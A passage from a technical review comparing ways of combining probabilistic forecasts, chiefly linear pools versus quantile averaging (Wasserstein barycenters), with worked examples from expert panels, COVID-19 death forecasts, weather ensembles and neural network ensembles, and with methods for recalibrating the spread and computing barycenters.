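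Two panels show why it is difficult to predict how well quantile averaging will do. In a panel on the effect of IQ on earnings, the quantile average had a p-value of 0.45, against 0.70 for the equally weighted pool. In a panel on oil, it had a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion, against 0.88 for the pool. The experts' average informativeness was almost the same in both panels, and both included experts whose intervals didn't overlap. The results differed because of where the true values fell, which nobody could have known from the forecasts.

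The quantile average also gave worse point forecasts. Cooke reports the error of each combined median as a fraction of the true value. The geometric mean of these errors was 0.43 for the equally weighted linear pool and 0.63 for the equally weighted average of the experts' medians. A few very large errors raised the arithmetic means to 3.8 and 1,472, respectively.

A single expert who is wrong by several orders of magnitude can badly distort an average of medians. If four experts give medians of 10 and a fifth gives 10,000, the average is 2,008, while the linear pool's median stays close to 10 if the first four are fairly confident. Weighting experts by performance reduced the geometric mean error for averaged medians from 0.63 to 0.42, which is about the same as the equally weighted pool's error. Much of the problem therefore came from giving poor experts the same weight as good ones.

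### Epidemic forecasts and the median

Epidemic forecasters had the same problem with outliers. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly quantile forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them. Cooke lists the Hub among those that adopted quantile averaging. It did average quantiles at first, but in July 2020 it switched to the median of the teams' quantiles at each level.

The median protects the combined forecast from a single extreme value, which is useful for a project that publishes every week and has little time to check for modelling errors.

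The evidence from point forecasts is mixed on whether medians are generally better than means. In the literature that Wang and colleagues review, one study found no significant difference, another favoured the mean, and others favoured the median.

The Hub's later record also can't show whether averaging quantiles is better than averaging probabilities, because after the switch the Hub used neither.

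A median has its own weakness when models describe rival scenarios, as in the outbreak that Howerton and colleagues simulated. Suppose three of five models assume that immunity fades, the other two assume that it lasts, and the two groups' forecasts don't overlap. The median at every probability level then comes from the group of three, so the combined forecast gives the other scenario no probability, while a linear pool would give it 40 percent.

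### Weather several weeks ahead

Weather centres run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the results serves as a probabilistic forecast. The usual way to combine several models is to put all their runs together, which is a linear pool. Le Coz and colleagues compared this with a Wasserstein barycenter in the final version of their study, published in September 2026. They used models from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the national centres of the United States, Canada and South Korea.

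The study covered 90 forecasts for Europe over seven winters. The outcomes were weekly averages of temperature, wind speed and the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, which describes large-scale weather patterns. All four models had equal weights. The barycenter treated the four weeks of each forecast as one joint distribution and used a normal approximation, so it wasn't exactly the same as averaging quantiles week by week. It still had the same mean as the linear pool and a smaller spread.

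Le Coz and colleagues found that the barycenter and the linear pool had similar average CRPS for all three variables. The barycenter beat climatology significantly more often than the linear pool did. Climatology is a simple forecast made from the weather on the same dates in the previous 30 years. The two methods were about equally likely to fail badly, with a CRPS more than twice that of climatology.

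A method can beat climatology more often than the linear pool does and still score worse than the linear pool on most days. This is because a day when both methods beat climatology counts equally for both, even if one scored much better. Their average CRPS was similar, so neither method had a large overall advantage.

The effect of the linear pool's extra spread depended on the region. Le Coz and colleagues divided each forecast's standard deviation by the root mean square error of its mean, a ratio that should be about one for a calibrated forecast. For temperature, all four models had too much spread over Scandinavia and too little over the Mediterranean. The linear pool increased the excess over Scandinavia and reduced the shortfall over the Mediterranean, so the better method can vary even within one study.

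The data preparation probably helped the barycenter. Before combining the models, Le Coz and colleagues used each model's past forecasts and the observed climate to adjust its mean and variance. This should remove some of the bias and overconfidence that would otherwise make the linear pool's extra spread useful. With only 90 forecasts, they didn't test extreme events, so the study provides little evidence about which method is better in the tails.

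Combining the models mattered more than how they were combined. Both methods scored at least as well as the best single model on every measure, although the improvement in CRPS over ECMWF was not significant for temperature. ECMWF was the strongest of the four models for temperature and wind. But combining the other three with either method gave about the same CRPS as ECMWF and fewer bad failures. Fitting the weights to the CRPS improved the scores little and sometimes made them slightly worse.

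*Model aggregation using optimal transport and applications in wind speed forecasting* (Papayiannis, Galanis and Yannacopoulos, 2018) presents a method for forecasting wind at a particular place between the grid points of weather models. The method first combines the models' distributions in Wasserstein space, then uses a form of quantile regression to convert the result into a forecast for that place. Papayiannis and colleagues report better results than existing methods for monitoring extreme winds. But the regression could account for much of the improvement, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of using the barycenter instead of the linear pool.

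### Ensembles of neural networks

A neural network usually starts training from random weights, so training it twice on the same data gives slightly different forecasts. Forecasters often train several copies and combine their forecasts. This is a good test of Wasserstein barycenters against linear pools because the copies' forecasts differ mainly by chance, not because the copies make different assumptions.

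Many people who average the outputs of several neural networks choose between the two methods without noticing. Averaging the outputs is the same as averaging quantiles if each network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, but it gives a linear pool if each outputs probabilities for a fixed set of ranges.

Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, compared linear pools with quantile averaging on forecasts of wind gusts over Germany up to 18 hours ahead. They trained 100 networks of each of three types, which produced normal-like distributions, flexible quantile functions and histograms, respectively, and combined 2 to 40 networks at a time. For the first two types, the linear pool reduced the CRPS by up to 1.6 percent relative to the average score of the single networks, and quantile averaging reduced it by more.

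Their simulations gave less uniform results. In one, the true distribution was normal and the networks that produced normal forecasts were close to calibrated. Quantile averaging closed up to 12.5 percent of the gap between those networks' average CRPS and the best possible CRPS, while the linear pool closed at most 2.5 percent. In another simulation, the true distribution was skewed, so normal forecasts had the wrong shape. The linear pool did better for the normal forecasts, quantile averaging did better for the histograms, and the two performed equally well for the flexible forecasts.

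*Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles* (Schulz, Köhler and Lerch, 2026) extended the comparison to 12 data sets, ranging from 308 to almost 380,000 cases, and seven methods of producing an ensemble. Some methods train many separate networks, while others train one network and vary it at random when it forecasts, for example by switching off some of its units.

With equal weights, quantile averaging beat the linear pool about half the time for the normal and flexible forecasts, and about three-quarters of the time for histograms. It also won more often on larger data sets and for ensembles made by varying a single network.

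The calibration of the individual networks explained much of the pattern. The linear pool tended to do better when the networks' 90 percent intervals contained too few outcomes, and quantile averaging tended to do better when the networks were calibrated or underconfident. Two of the data sets show that the degree of overconfidence matters. The results below are for networks that issue normal distributions:

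| Data set | Cases | Single networks | Linear pool | Quantile average | Better CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 506 | Strongly overconfident | Calibrated | Still overconfident | Linear pool |
| Movements of a robot arm | 8,192 | Overconfident | Underconfident | Calibrated | Quantile average |

Small data sets make overconfidence more likely because a network can fit noise and then underestimate its errors on new cases. This may be why the linear pool did better on the smallest of the 12 data sets. But it was also clearly better on one of the larger ones, with more than 45,000 cases, so size alone doesn't reliably predict which method will do better.

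The test was slightly unfair to the linear pool. For the normal forecasts, Schulz and colleagues calculated the quantile average exactly but approximated the linear pool with 1,000 random draws. Using a sample of that size raises the expected CRPS of a calibrated forecast by 0.1 percent. That is too little to explain the clear wins for quantile averaging, but it could have decided some close cases.

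As with the weather models, combining forecasts mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods improved on the average single network in most cases. Combining just two networks gave nearly half of the largest improvement Schulz and colleagues observed for each method, and combining eight gave about 90 percent.

### Why overconfidence can favour either method

A simple model shows why either method can forecast better when the candidates are overconfident. Suppose outcomes have variance 1 around an unknown mean. Ten candidates each estimate this mean with an independent error of variance 0.5. A candidate's error in predicting an outcome therefore has variance 1.5, and a calibrated candidate would state that variance.

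Averaging the ten centres reduces the variance of the estimation error from 0.5 to 0.05, so the total error of the combined mean has variance 1.05. If the forecasts are normal with equal variances, the barycenter has that same variance. The linear pool adds the variance between the ten centres, which is 0.45 on average.

| Variance each candidate states | Outcomes inside its 90% interval | Barycenter's variance | Linear pool's average variance | Correct variance |
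|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 90% | 1.5 | 1.95 | 1.05 |
| 1.05 | 83% | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.6 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

If the candidates are calibrated, the barycenter and the linear pool are both too wide, but the barycenter's variance is closer to correct. If the candidates are mildly overconfident, the barycenter has the correct variance. The linear pool has the correct variance only when they are severely overconfident. The robot-arm data resemble the mildly overconfident case, and the Boston data resemble the severely overconfident one.

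The case in the middle row may be common for neural networks. A network can learn from its data how much outcomes vary, but its forecast doesn't include the error from randomness in its own training. Averaging the networks' forecasts removes most of that error, so the forecast variance can be about right for the combined forecast even though it is too small for each network alone.

This changes if the candidates also share an error, for example because they all use the same faulty data. Averaging can't reduce a shared error. If its variance is 0.45, the correct variance for the combined forecast rises from 1.05 to 1.5. When each candidate's stated variance is 1.05, the linear pool has the correct variance and the barycenter is too narrow.

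The candidates in these two cases state the same variance and disagree by the same amount, so which method will do better can't be judged from their forecasts alone, but it can be judged from past outcomes. With the shared error, each candidate's 90 percent interval would contain 77 percent of outcomes instead of 83 percent, and the combined mean would be less accurate. This fits Cooke's experience with the panels on earnings and oil, where the difference could be seen only once the true values were known.

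The model fits several of the other results. Most of Cooke's experts failed the calibration test, and the linear pool did better. The market models that Taylor and Wang combined tended to understate risk, and the linear pool did slightly better when all 90 were combined. The mean and variance of the weather models' forecasts had already been corrected, and the two methods performed nearly equally well.

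The economic survey fits the model less well. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* reports that quantile averaging did better even when the linear pool was overconfident. The model predicts the opposite in that case, because the pool is wider than the quantile average. But the model compares only variances and leaves out differences in shape, which could decide the result when the forecasters disagree so little that the two methods have almost the same spread.

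The model also treats all disagreement as estimation error. Schulz and colleagues suggest that a linear pool may represent the possible outcomes better when the models or their inputs differ, and Howerton and colleagues make a similar argument.

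## Can a combined forecast with the wrong spread be corrected?

A combined forecast with the wrong spread can be corrected if there are enough past outcomes to show the error. One method widens a barycenter that is too narrow, another produces a forecast between the barycenter and the linear pool, and others reshape the combined forecast afterwards. Improvements in tests have mostly been modest, and correcting a forecast that was already close to calibrated has sometimes made it worse.

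### Widening the barycenter

Cumings-Menon and Shin widen the barycenter by changing the distance that defines it. In one variable, the cheapest transport plan normally sends each starting point to a single destination. They penalize such concentrated plans by adding a term to the cost:

W²_γ(F, G) = min over couplings of { E|X − Y|² + γ ∫∫ φ(x, y) log φ(x, y) dx dy },

where φ is the joint density of the plan and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The double integral is the plan's negative entropy, which is lower when the plan spreads its mass more widely. Computer scientists introduced this penalty to speed up calculations, but it also changes the answer.

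Suppose every candidate is normal with variance σ², and the barycenter is N(m, s²). Under a normal plan with correlation ρ, the expected squared distance to a candidate with mean μ is (m − μ)² + s² + σ² − 2ρsσ. The mean m appears nowhere else, so the best m is still the average of the candidates' means. The terms that depend on s and ρ are

s² − 2ρsσ − γ log s − (γ/2) log(1 − ρ²).

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2s − 2ρσ = γ/s and 2sσ = γρ/(1 − ρ²). Both equations hold when ρ = σ/s and

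s² = σ² + γ/2.

This is the variance of a candidate plus independent noise with variance γ/2. For example, with γ = 2, the barycenter of N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) changes from N(2, 1) to N(2, 2).

The regularization adds the same variance however much the forecasters disagree, whereas the linear pool's extra variance depends on their disagreement. With γ = 8, the regularized barycenter of N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) is N(2, 5), which has the same variance as the linear pool but only one peak. Their tails still differ, with a 99 percent VaR of 7.20 for the barycenter and 6.05 for the pool.

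The penalty can also shift the mean if the outcome is bounded. For a quantity between 0 and 1, a very large γ makes the barycenter nearly uniform, so its mean is near one half whatever the candidates predict.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Cumings-Menon and Shin choose the γ that would have given past outcomes the highest total log density. For normal candidates with equal variances, the estimate is

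γ = 2 × max(mean squared error of the combined mean − σ², 0).

In the earlier model of ten candidates, the correct variance for the combined forecast was 1.05. If each candidate has a variance of 0.6, the formula gives γ = 0.9, which adds the missing 0.45. If each has a variance of 1.5, the barycenter is too wide and γ would have to be −0.9 to correct it. But γ can't be negative in this method, so it is set to zero and the forecast stays too wide.

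The term −γ log s in the calculation above widens the barycenter. *Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters* (Janati, Cuturi and Gramfort, 2020) compares this version of the penalty with two that don't. The first penalizes only the dependence between X and Y, which removes the widening effect. The variance is then σ² − γ/2, and the barycenter collapses to a single point once γ/2 reaches the candidates' average variance. The second subtracts half of each distribution's regularized distance to itself, which leaves the variance at exactly σ².

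Anyone using software for regularized barycenters therefore needs to know which penalty it applies. The penalty that shrinks the spread could in principle correct a barycenter that is too wide, but Janati and colleagues wanted to remove blur from barycenters and did not test this penalty on forecasts.

### Fourteen artificial inflation forecasters

Cumings-Menon and Shin tested their method by forecasting US inflation one quarter ahead from 2001 to 2018. They built 14 statistical models, each of which predicted inflation from the past year's values of inflation, GDP growth and one other variable, such as housing starts, oil prices or consumer sentiment. Each model used the latest 20 years of data and produced a normal distribution as its forecast. They weighted the 14 forecasts equally.

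Plain quantile averaging scored slightly better than the fourth-best forecaster. The regularized barycenter scored better than the best forecaster, even when γ was chosen each quarter using only earlier outcomes. Its log score was 0.11 per quarter higher than that of quantile averaging, with a standard error of 0.06, so it gave the actual outcome about 12 percent more density in a typical quarter. The gain was 0.13 in the first half of the period and 0.09 in the second.

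With only 72 quarters of data, the gain is significant at the 10 percent level but not the 5 percent level. The design also favoured widening, because the forecasters probably understated their uncertainty. They treated their estimated coefficients as exact, although each inflation equation had 13 of them. Cumings-Menon and Shin did not report a linear pool's score, so the study doesn't show whether the penalty is a better way to add spread than averaging probabilities.

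### Averaging along a slanted line

Taylor and Meng average the candidates' distribution functions along a slanted line, between the linear pool's vertical averaging and the barycenter's horizontal averaging. They call this angular combining.

The line has the equation y = t(c − x), where t is the tangent of its angle θ to the horizontal. It slopes downwards, so it crosses each rising distribution function once, at a point (x_j, F_j(x_j)). The average of these points lies on the combined distribution function:

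F(Σ w_j x_j) = Σ w_j F_j(x_j).

Repeating this for every c gives the whole function. For N(0, 1) and N(4, 1), one line with t = 0.1 crosses the first curve at (0.50, 0.69) and the second at (3.68, 0.37). Their midpoint is (2.09, 0.53), so under the combined forecast the probability of an outcome of at most 2.09 is 53 percent.

With equal weights, the result has the same mean as the linear pool and the barycenter, and a smaller variance than the pool. Taylor and Meng also prove that its variance increases with the angle when the candidates have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and the same spread. The centre and the tails change at very different rates, however:

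| Steepness t | Density at 2 | VaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (barycenter) | 0.40 | 4.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 5.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 5.95 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 6.04 |
| Vertical (linear pool) | 0.05 | 6.05 |

At t = 0.1, the forecast's centre is close to the barycenter's, and its tail is close to the linear pool's. Far out in the tail, all the distribution functions are close to 1, so a sloping line crosses them at almost the same value of x. Averaging along the line is therefore almost the same as averaging vertically, whatever the angle.

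The angle depends on the scale of the horizontal axis, so Taylor and Meng rescale that axis to length 1. A 45-degree line then falls from 1 to 0 across the whole range of outcomes. They try every whole-number angle from 0 to 90 degrees and keep the one with the best past score.

### Results for COVID-19 deaths

Taylor and Meng tested the method on forecasts that teams sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The forecasts were for weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, covering the whole country, the 50 states and Washington, D.C. They used the first 10 weeks only for fitting and the next 74 for testing, refitting the angle every week. The scores below are percentage improvements over quantile averaging, with equal weights throughout. The overall score is the average quantile loss at 23 levels, which approximates the CRPS.

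| Method | Overall score | Score for 95% intervals | Outcomes inside 95% intervals | Outcomes inside 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 0 | 0 | 88% | 51% |
| Linear pool | 4.7 | −13.2 | 96% | 62% |
| Whichever of the two had the better past score | 3.8 | −3.5 | 93% | 57% |
| Angular combining | 5.5 | 3.3 | 94% | 54% |

Angular combining had the best scores overall and for 95 percent intervals. For the national series, though, quantile averaging was slightly better overall, and the linear pool was 5.8 percent worse than quantile averaging.

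No single angle suited the whole distribution. Across the states, fixed angles of about 80 to 85 degrees gave the best overall scores, while 15 to 40 degrees worked best for the 95 percent intervals. Someone who cares mainly about the tails should therefore choose the angle using a score for the tails.

Simpler methods did at least as well as angular combining overall. The median of the forecasts, which has no parameters to fit, improved on quantile averaging by 6.6 percent, and a linear pool that first dropped the forecasts with the highest and lowest means improved on it by 7.4 percent. Angular combining reached 7.3 percent only when it gave more accurate teams more weight.

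Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, let the angle change across the distribution by drawing the lines through a few fixed points. In some cases where a single angle can't do so, the result can be narrower than the barycenter or wider than the linear pool. On the second half of the COVID-19 data, their method improved the overall score by 4.0 percent compared with the linear pool and angular combining improved it by 2.2 percent, while quantile averaging was 4.5 percent worse. Their method's 95 percent intervals were about half as wide as the linear pool's.

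Yu and colleagues also point out that, in the original method, one extreme forecast can stretch the horizontal axis so far that the same angle means something quite different the next week. They measure angles relative to the linear pool's quantiles instead.

### Narrowing the linear pool

The spread-adjusted linear pool of Gneiting and Ranjan stretches or shrinks each candidate around its own median by a factor c before pooling. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) describes its use for weather forecasts. For normal candidates, the adjustment multiplies each standard deviation by c. The pool of N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) then has variance c² + 4, which can't fall below 4 because shrinking the candidates doesn't bring their means closer together.

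The centered linear pool does remove it. Wu and Griffin credit this approach to a 2022 paper by Knüppel and Krüger. It shifts every candidate to the combined mean m before averaging the probabilities:

F(y) = Σ w_j F_j(y + m_j − m),

where m_j is candidate j's mean. The variance is then the average of the candidates' variances, and the method needs no past data. If the candidates differ only by a shift, the centered pool is identical to the barycenter. For N(0, 1) and N(4, 9), its variance is 5, compared with 4 for the barycenter and 9 for the linear pool. It can still be too wide, as in the example of two forecasters who each see half of the information. There it gives the same variance as the barycenter, 2 instead of 1.5.

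The beta-transformed linear pool uses past outcomes to correct the probabilities themselves:

F(y) = B(Σ w_j F_j(y)),

where B is the distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If both are 1, B changes nothing. If they are equal and above 1, B moves probability from the tails to the middle, and if they are equal and below 1, it does the reverse. Unequal values can also correct a forecast that is systematically too high or too low.

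The same transformation works on a barycenter. In the example where the variance is 2 instead of 1.5, setting α = β = 1.27 lowers the 99 percent VaR from 3.29 to 2.86 above the mean, compared with the correct figure of 2.85.

Gneiting and Ranjan prove that the beta-transformed pool is flexible enough to give the PIT the variance of a calibrated forecast. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) concludes from this that the combined forecast will be calibrated, but that doesn't follow, because PITs can have the right variance without being evenly spread. For example, the beta-transformed pool of N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) with α = β = 2 still has two peaks.

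Wu and Griffin report that the spread-adjusted and beta-transformed pools both corrected the linear pool's excess width in Gneiting and Ranjan's tests on S&P 500 returns and daily temperatures. On the COVID-19 data, the beta transformation worsened the equally weighted linear pool's overall score, reducing its advantage over quantile averaging from 4.7 to 3.1 percent. But it helped on the national series, where the pool had been much too wide.

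Taylor and Meng also tried a one-parameter recalibration method. It raised the linear pool's advantage to 7.1 percent but made quantile averaging 0.9 percent worse. This is one of the few direct tests of recalibrating a quantile average.

### Corrections that change over time

A forecast may be too wide in calm years and too narrow in a crisis. A single correction fitted to all the data averages the two errors and may fix neither. Wu and Griffin propose a correction that changes over time. It replaces the combined forecast F(y) with τ(F(y)), where τ increases from 0 to 1. For τ, they use either a beta distribution function with two parameters or a more flexible spline, which has 13 parameters in their applications.

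After each outcome, the method moves the parameters a small step in the direction that would most have improved the log score. It runs five versions, four that adapt at different speeds and one that never changes, and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. A refinement adds a small neural network that adjusts the correction based on the shape of the current forecast, so the method can react before any outcome shows a problem.

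Wu and Griffin compared these methods with fixed corrections, which they refitted periodically to all past data. The method without the network beat the fixed correction in only one of seven simulated settings, the one where the forecasts alternated between too narrow and too wide. With the beta function, its log score there was better than the fixed correction's by 0.09 per period. When the error was constant, adapting to recent outcomes mostly added noise. The network did much better when the error could be inferred from the pool's shape. It improved the log score by about 0.2 in the first period after the forecasters began to disagree widely, while the other methods gained almost nothing for at least 30 periods.

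The gains were smaller on real data. For monthly returns on nine currencies from 1990 to 2020, the linear pool of 32 models was already close to calibrated, and no correction improved its log score significantly at the 5 percent level. The fixed spline worsened the score by about 0.04 per month for the Norwegian krone and the Canadian dollar. Corrections helped more with another combination method, whose intervals were too wide. The adaptive beta correction improved that method's log score by up to 0.05 per month for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen.

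For US inflation from 1961 to 2014, the linear pool of four models tended to predict too high. Every correction made the PITs pass the tests of uniformity, but the scores varied:

| Correction | Change in log score | Improvement in 95% interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed beta | +0.032 | 4% |
| Adaptive beta | +0.026 | 9% |
| Fixed spline | −0.045 | 6% |
| Adaptive spline | +0.013 | 2% |

None of the changes in log score is statistically significant, but the interval gains for the two adaptive corrections are. The fixed beta correction's advantage in the table is not robust, because the correction lowered the log score by 0.068 over a shorter period of 100 quarters.

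### How much data, and what happens to the tails?

Wu and Griffin prove that the expected gain in log score from correcting a forecast can't exceed a measure of how far the PITs are from uniform. This limit is often small. If a normal forecast has a variance of 2 and the correct variance is 1.5, a perfect correction improves the expected log score by only 0.019.

Estimating the correction reduces its benefit by roughly the number of parameters divided by twice the number of past outcomes. In this example, a correction with one parameter needs about 27 outcomes before it improves the forecast, one with two parameters needs about 53, and one with 13 needs about 350. The last figure is almost 90 years of quarterly data, which helps explain why the fixed spline did badly on inflation.

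| Method | Parameters | Effect on spread | Effect on the far upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized barycenter | 1 | Only widens | Adds the same variance regardless of disagreement (equal-variance normals) |
| Angular combining | 1 | Narrower than the linear pool, usually wider than the barycenter | Approaches the linear pool's tail |
| Centered linear pool | 0 | Removes disagreement about the mean | Keeps the widest candidate's tail, scaled by its weight |
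| Beta correction | 2 | Widens or narrows | Changes how quickly the tail thins out |
| Spline correction | 13 | Widens or narrows | Multiplies tail probabilities by a constant |

The beta correction needs particular care with large losses, because it changes a small upper-tail probability p to approximately a constant times p^β. With α = β = 1.27, the probability of exceeding a given large loss might fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 91,000. If the forecast has a power-law tail with index 3, the index rises to 3.8. This works well when the whole distribution is too wide, as in the normal example, but if only the middle is too wide, the correction can make a realistic tail much too thin. The mistake won't show up in a few dozen past outcomes, because they contain almost no extreme losses.

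In the inflation study, Wu and Griffin also scored each tail separately. The fixed beta correction improved the score for low inflation by 0.044 but worsened the score for high inflation by 0.018. The largest improvement for high inflation from any of the six corrections was 0.002, so recalibration was almost no help to someone worried mainly about high inflation.

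## How is it computed from samples, from a few quantiles, and for several variables?

For one variable, computing the barycenter takes little more than sorting and averaging. The upper tail is less reliable, because small samples and short lists of quantiles contain little information about large losses. For several variables, a fast method exists for normal forecasts, but the general problem quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The result then also depends on the units of each variable.

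### Sorting and averaging samples

Many models forecast by simulation, so their forecasts are lists of equally likely draws. If the lists have the same length, the barycenter comes from sorting each list and averaging the draws of the same rank. Suppose two models of a loss produce three draws each:

| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Second model | 3 | 4 | 8 |
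| Barycenter, equal weights | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Barycenter, weights 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.5 | 4 | 9.5 |

It is easy to forget to sort the draws before averaging them. If one model produced 4, 1, 10 and the other 8, 3, 4, averaging them unsorted gives 6, 2 and 7. The mean is still 5, but the variance is 4.7 instead of the 8.7 that sorting gives. The linear pool needs no sorting because it keeps all six draws.

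Lists of different lengths need one more step. Suppose one model gives the draws 0 and 6 and another gives 1, 4 and 10. The first model's quantile function jumps at level 1/2, and the second's jumps at 1/3 and 2/3. Between neighbouring jumps, both functions are constant, so there are four pairs of values to average:

| Probability levels | First model | Second model | Barycenter |
|---|---|---|---|
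| 0 to 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

The barycenter gives these four values probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The same method works if the draws have unequal probabilities. The four weather models that Le Coz and colleagues combined had 51, 48, 21 and 32 runs, so for a single quantity their barycenter would have up to 130 different values.

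### When each sample is small

A small sample usually makes the tails look too thin. In a sample of seven draws, every quantile above level 6/7 is the largest draw. For draws from N(0, 1), the largest of seven is 1.35 on average, but the true 95 and 99 percent quantiles are 1.64 and 2.33. The sample's ES at either level is also the largest draw.

Averaging more forecasts doesn't remove the bias in the estimated quantiles, because all the forecasts share it. Peng, Stijven and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* that the averaged quantile converges to the wrong value as more distributions are averaged. The linear pool doesn't have this problem, because the share of draws below a given value is an unbiased estimate of the probability of falling below it.

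Without further assumptions, no method can recover the barycenter from small samples. Suppose there is only one draw from each of a large number of distributions, and the draws together look like N(0, 2). Every distribution could be N(0, 2), which would make the barycenter N(0, 2) too. But the distributions could also be N(μ, 1) with means μ that follow N(0, 1), which would produce the same data but make the barycenter N(0, 1).

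Peng and colleagues get around this by assuming that F(x), the probability a distribution gives to values at or below x, varies between distributions in a known form, such as a beta distribution. For a fixed x, they count how many draws from each distribution are at or below x. Each count is binomial with success probability F(x), so they can use the counts from many distributions to estimate how F(x) varies.

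The last step uses the fact that a distribution's 95 percent quantile is at most x exactly when F(x) is at least 0.95. The share of distributions with F(x) of at least 0.95 is therefore the share whose 95 percent quantile is at most x. Computing this share for many values of x shows how the 95 percent quantiles are distributed, and their mean is the barycenter's 95 percent quantile.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated distributions with 3 to 10 draws each. The beta assumption was correct in the first experiment and wrong in the second. The table shows root mean squared errors in the barycenter's quantiles:

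| Method | First experiment, levels 1–99% | First experiment, levels 95–99% | Second experiment, levels 1–99% | Second experiment, levels 95–99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the sample quantiles | 0.250 | 1.254 | 0.605 | 1.077 |
| Beta assumption | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.237 | 0.205 |
| Flexible curve (spline) | 0.066 | 0.184 | 0.164 | 0.399 |

The correction reduced the error even when the beta assumption was wrong, but its confidence intervals were then unreliable.

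The method was designed for HIV studies, in which researchers may have about seven viral sequences from each of several dozen participants. It needs many distributions from one population (the smallest simulations used 50), so someone combining five forecasts can't use it in the same way.

The simplest remedy is usually to draw more samples. With 1,000 draws from N(0, 1), the estimated 99 percent quantile is only about 0.02 too low on average. If each model run takes a lot of computing, older runs can help. The Korean weather model in the study by Le Coz and colleagues produced only four runs a day, so they added the runs from the previous seven days to get 32, although the added runs started from older information.

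### When forecasters give only a few quantiles

If all forecasters report quantiles at the same levels, their quantiles can be averaged directly at those levels, and only the barycenter's quantiles at other levels need interpolation. Linear interpolation between the shared levels gives the same result before or after averaging. If the forecasters report quantiles at different levels, each forecast must be interpolated before averaging.

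Beyond the highest reported level, there is nothing to interpolate towards. Suppose two forecasts of a loss both have a median of 0, and their 95 percent quantiles are 8 and 12. With equal weights, the barycenter has a median of 0 and a 95 percent quantile of 10. Its more extreme figures depend on the assumed tail:

| Assumed shape | ES at 95% | VaR at 99% | ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No losses above the last quantile | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
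| Normal | 12.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 |
| Student t with three degrees of freedom | 16.5 | 19.3 | 29.8 |

All three rows fit the reported quantiles equally well, but their ES at the 99 percent level differs by a factor of three. Software that holds the last quantile constant into the tail uses the first row's assumption, which almost always makes the ES too low.

Reporting a higher quantile only partly helps to determine ES. If the barycenter's quantiles are 20 at the 97.5 percent level and 30 at the 99 percent level, its ES at 97.5 percent must be at least 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24. ES has no upper limit, because two-fifths of the levels it averages lie above 99 percent, where the quantiles could be arbitrarily large.

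The barycenter's ES is the weighted average of the candidates' ES, so asking forecasters for their ES as well as their quantiles avoids the problem. Otherwise, whoever combines the forecasts has to choose a tail for each one. An error of 10 in the ES of a candidate with weight 0.2 changes the barycenter's ES by 2.

### Why several variables are harder

Suppose each forecast covers two losses jointly, such as those on a bank's loans and its bonds. Pairs of losses have no natural order, so there is no quantile function to average.

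Averaging the quantiles of each loss separately leaves the dependence between the losses undefined. If both averaged distributions are N(0, 1), the chance that both losses exceed their 95 percent quantiles could be anything from 0 to 5 percent. It is 0.25 percent if the losses are independent.

The general definition of the barycenter determines the dependence between variables. A draw from the barycenter is the weighted average of one draw from each candidate forecast, with the draws coupled so that they are as close together as possible on average. With several variables, finding this coupling is a separate optimization problem.

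### Normal forecasts of several variables

If every candidate is a multivariate normal distribution, the barycenter is too. Its means are the weighted averages of the candidates' means. Write C_j for candidate j's covariance matrix, which contains its variances and covariances. If at least one C_j is invertible, the barycenter's covariance matrix S is the only invertible covariance matrix that satisfies

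S = Σ w_j (S^½ C_j S^½)^½,

where M^½ is the matrix square root, the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives M when multiplied by itself. With one variable, this reduces to averaging the standard deviations.

S appears on both sides, so solving the equation usually takes repeated approximation. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2015), in *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space*, start from any invertible covariance matrix S and replace it with

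S^(−½) (Σ w_j (S^½ C_j S^½)^½)² S^(−½).

They prove that repeating this step converges to the right answer. For two random candidates, the method took about 7 steps on average with two variables and 32 with 50 variables. Repeatedly putting S into the right-hand side of the original equation took about 21 and 186 steps, respectively, and had no proof of convergence.

One step can be enough when the covariance matrices have the same principal axes. Suppose two forecasters both give each of two losses the distribution N(0, 1), but one expects a correlation of 0.8 and the other −0.8. The principal axes of both covariance matrices are the sum and the difference of the losses. Along each axis, scaled to unit length, one forecaster's variance is 1.8 and the other's is 0.2. The average standard deviation is (1.342 + 0.447)/2 = 0.894, and its square is 0.8. So the barycenter has uncorrelated losses,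 each with a variance of 0.8.

The zero correlation is a natural compromise, but the smaller variance is a surprise. Both forecasters agree that each loss has a variance of 1, and the barycenter contradicts them. This affects VaR at the 99 percent level:

| Portfolio | Average of the two forecasters' VaR | Joint barycenter | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First loss only | 2.33 | 2.08 | 2.33 |
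| Sum of both losses | 2.94 | 2.94 | 3.90 |

If the forecasters are right about the first loss, it will exceed the joint barycenter's VaR 1.9 percent of the time instead of 1 percent.

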